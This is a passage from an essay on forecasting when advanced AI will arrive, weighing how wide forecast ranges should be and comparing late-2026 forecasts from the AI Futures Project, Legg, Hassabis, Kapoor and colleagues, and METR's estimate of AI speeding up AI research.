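The reply is therefore strong for quantities like the price of computing, which have long records and many small causes. It is weaker for AI abilities, and weakest for forecasts of an event that no trend measures. Even where the reply is strong, ranges should be somewhat wider because shocks persist. For a range that assumes independent yearly shocks, a reasonable minimum is to double the squared error, which makes the range about 1.4 times as wide.

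### Obstacles as well as inventions

People who argue for wider ranges often have in mind unexpected inventions, which would bring dates forward, but unexpected obstacles would push them back. In Farmer and Lafond's longest hindcasts, technologies tended to progress slightly more slowly than forecast, although the difference was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead and the data beyond that are thin.

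Forecasters can already see one obstacle, a shortage of data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that developers have so far improved their data by extracting what people already know, for example by paying experts to record how they solve problems. Once AI is better than those experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist, which is harder. The essay suggests that this might make each step of progress take 50% longer. It also says that the limited supply of good text on the internet held progress back in 2025, but that reinforcement learning and other new methods kept the overall pace up. Because these effects offset each other, a forecaster who had foreseen only one of them would have done worse than someone who had foreseen neither.

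Spending could matter more, since its growth has supplied most of the growth in training compute. If spending stopped rising and runs stopped getting longer, cheaper hardware alone would increase compute about 1.4-fold a year. In the example with a gap of six orders of magnitude, the central date would move from 3.5 years away to 5.2. With algorithms improving only 2-fold a year, the date would move from 6 years away to more than 13. Scale dependence would add to both delays. A shortage of electricity or chips, or a legal limit on the size of training runs, would have a similar effect.

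Recent forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, but AI experts had too. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect too much, and developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

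Todd included his own forecast from March 2025, in which he named four causes that he expected to keep working until 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation per answer, and software that lets models act as agents. All four have kept working so far, but the abilities he predicted for the end of 2026 were too modest. The early end of a forecast range should therefore allow for known causes having larger effects than expected, as well as for new causes. But 18 months is a short test, and one burst of fast progress would make nearly everyone's forecasts too slow at the same time.

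Which side of the range to widen more should depend on how far ahead the forecast looks. A forecast for the next year or two is more likely to make the errors Todd describes, because money already committed will pay for much of the computing. Over ten years or more, investors could lose patience, governments could act and good data could run short. Even when good and bad surprises are equally likely, they stretch the late side of the range more than the early side, as uncertain growth rates do.

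### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecast. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They define this roughly as a system so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65%, which shows how much the forecasters differed rather than how uncertain the arrival date is.

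Shane Legg has put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50% or more. Demis Hassabis, his DeepMind co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Hassabis sets a higher bar than Legg because he requires AGI to have the full range of human mental abilities.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects on society will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

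| Forecast | Causes it includes | Causes it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Compute, human researchers, automation of coding, AI's skill at choosing research directions | Data as a separate input, AI's help with designing and making chips, deliberate slowdowns |
| Legg and Hassabis | An overall judgment, with no separate terms | Impossible to tell |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Organisational change, regulation, the difficulty of open-ended work | Rates for any of the causes, and a date |

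Legg's estimate could allow for causes he cannot name, which no formal model does. But a single probability gives only one point of a distribution, so it doesn't show whether he would expect AGI in 2029 or 2060 if it doesn't arrive by 2028. His 2009 and 2011 forecasts were more informative because he also indicated how late AGI might come.

Kapoor and colleagues' forecast is mostly compatible with the others, since a company could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 while hospitals and courts take decades to change. The two sides disagree more directly about open-ended research, which a superhuman researcher would have to do well. The slower forecast gives no date or rate, so nobody will be able to score it as precisely as the faster one.

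The AI Futures Project has already been surprised by how much AI is speeding up AI progress. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they felt somewhat more confident because their evidence and modelling had improved. Less than three months later, they estimated from a METR report that the speed-up was 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive August distribution had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

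The cause was not absent from their model, which exists mainly to estimate how AI speeds up AI research. It was mis-sized, or else the METR estimate is too high. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details. METR estimated that scores on an internal index of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, which implies

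1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Keeping the 80% guess but using 1.1 and 2.9 gives speed-ups of about 1.1 and 2.5. A speed-up of 1.1 would leave little to explain, while 2.5 would make the August forecast look far too slow. Lifland and colleagues began looking for what had gone wrong in their model but had no firm conclusions when they published.

The August forecast shows how agreement between estimates can make forecasters too confident. The AI Futures Project used three measures to estimate when AI would fully automate coding: the length of tasks that models complete, the boost AI gives programmers, and the revenue of AI companies. All three gave similar dates, so Kokotajlo narrowed his range slightly. But the same improvements in AI drive all three measures, and the same people chose the parameters for each.

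Research on other technologies points to the same problem. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts that extrapolate costs over time with forecasts that relate costs to cumulative production. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so one is a poor check on the other.

In August, the forecasters allowed for unknown causes mainly by making their forecasts later. Halstead thought the model's probabilities of fully automated coding were overconfident, so he cut them from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by 2035. Lifland also moved his dates later, partly because the model might contain mistakes and partly because it did not treat data as a separate limit. These were sensible reasons to give more probability to late dates, but neither adjustment allowed for the faster progress that the forecasters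 estimated in November.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Forecasters should update their dates when the evidence changes, but a median that can move by more than a year in one quarter needs a range of several years.

Farmer and Lafond's results give a rough idea of how wide the error bars should be. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher requires one more year of progress at the normal rate, so the median arrival date is the end of 2027. With a 14-year record and yearly shocks worth 78% of a year's progress, there is a 20 to 24% chance that it has not arrived by the end of 2028, and a 10% chance that it takes longer than three to four years. The higher figures assume that shocks persist. Long delays should be more likely than these figures imply,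 because the calculation leaves out uncertainty about how much progress is required.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown, but on this calculation that would hardly be surprising. He may have good reasons for a narrower range, such as evidence from inside the companies, but past trends alone do not justify it. He also warns that plans should work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later, because small changes in acceleration can move the dates a lot.
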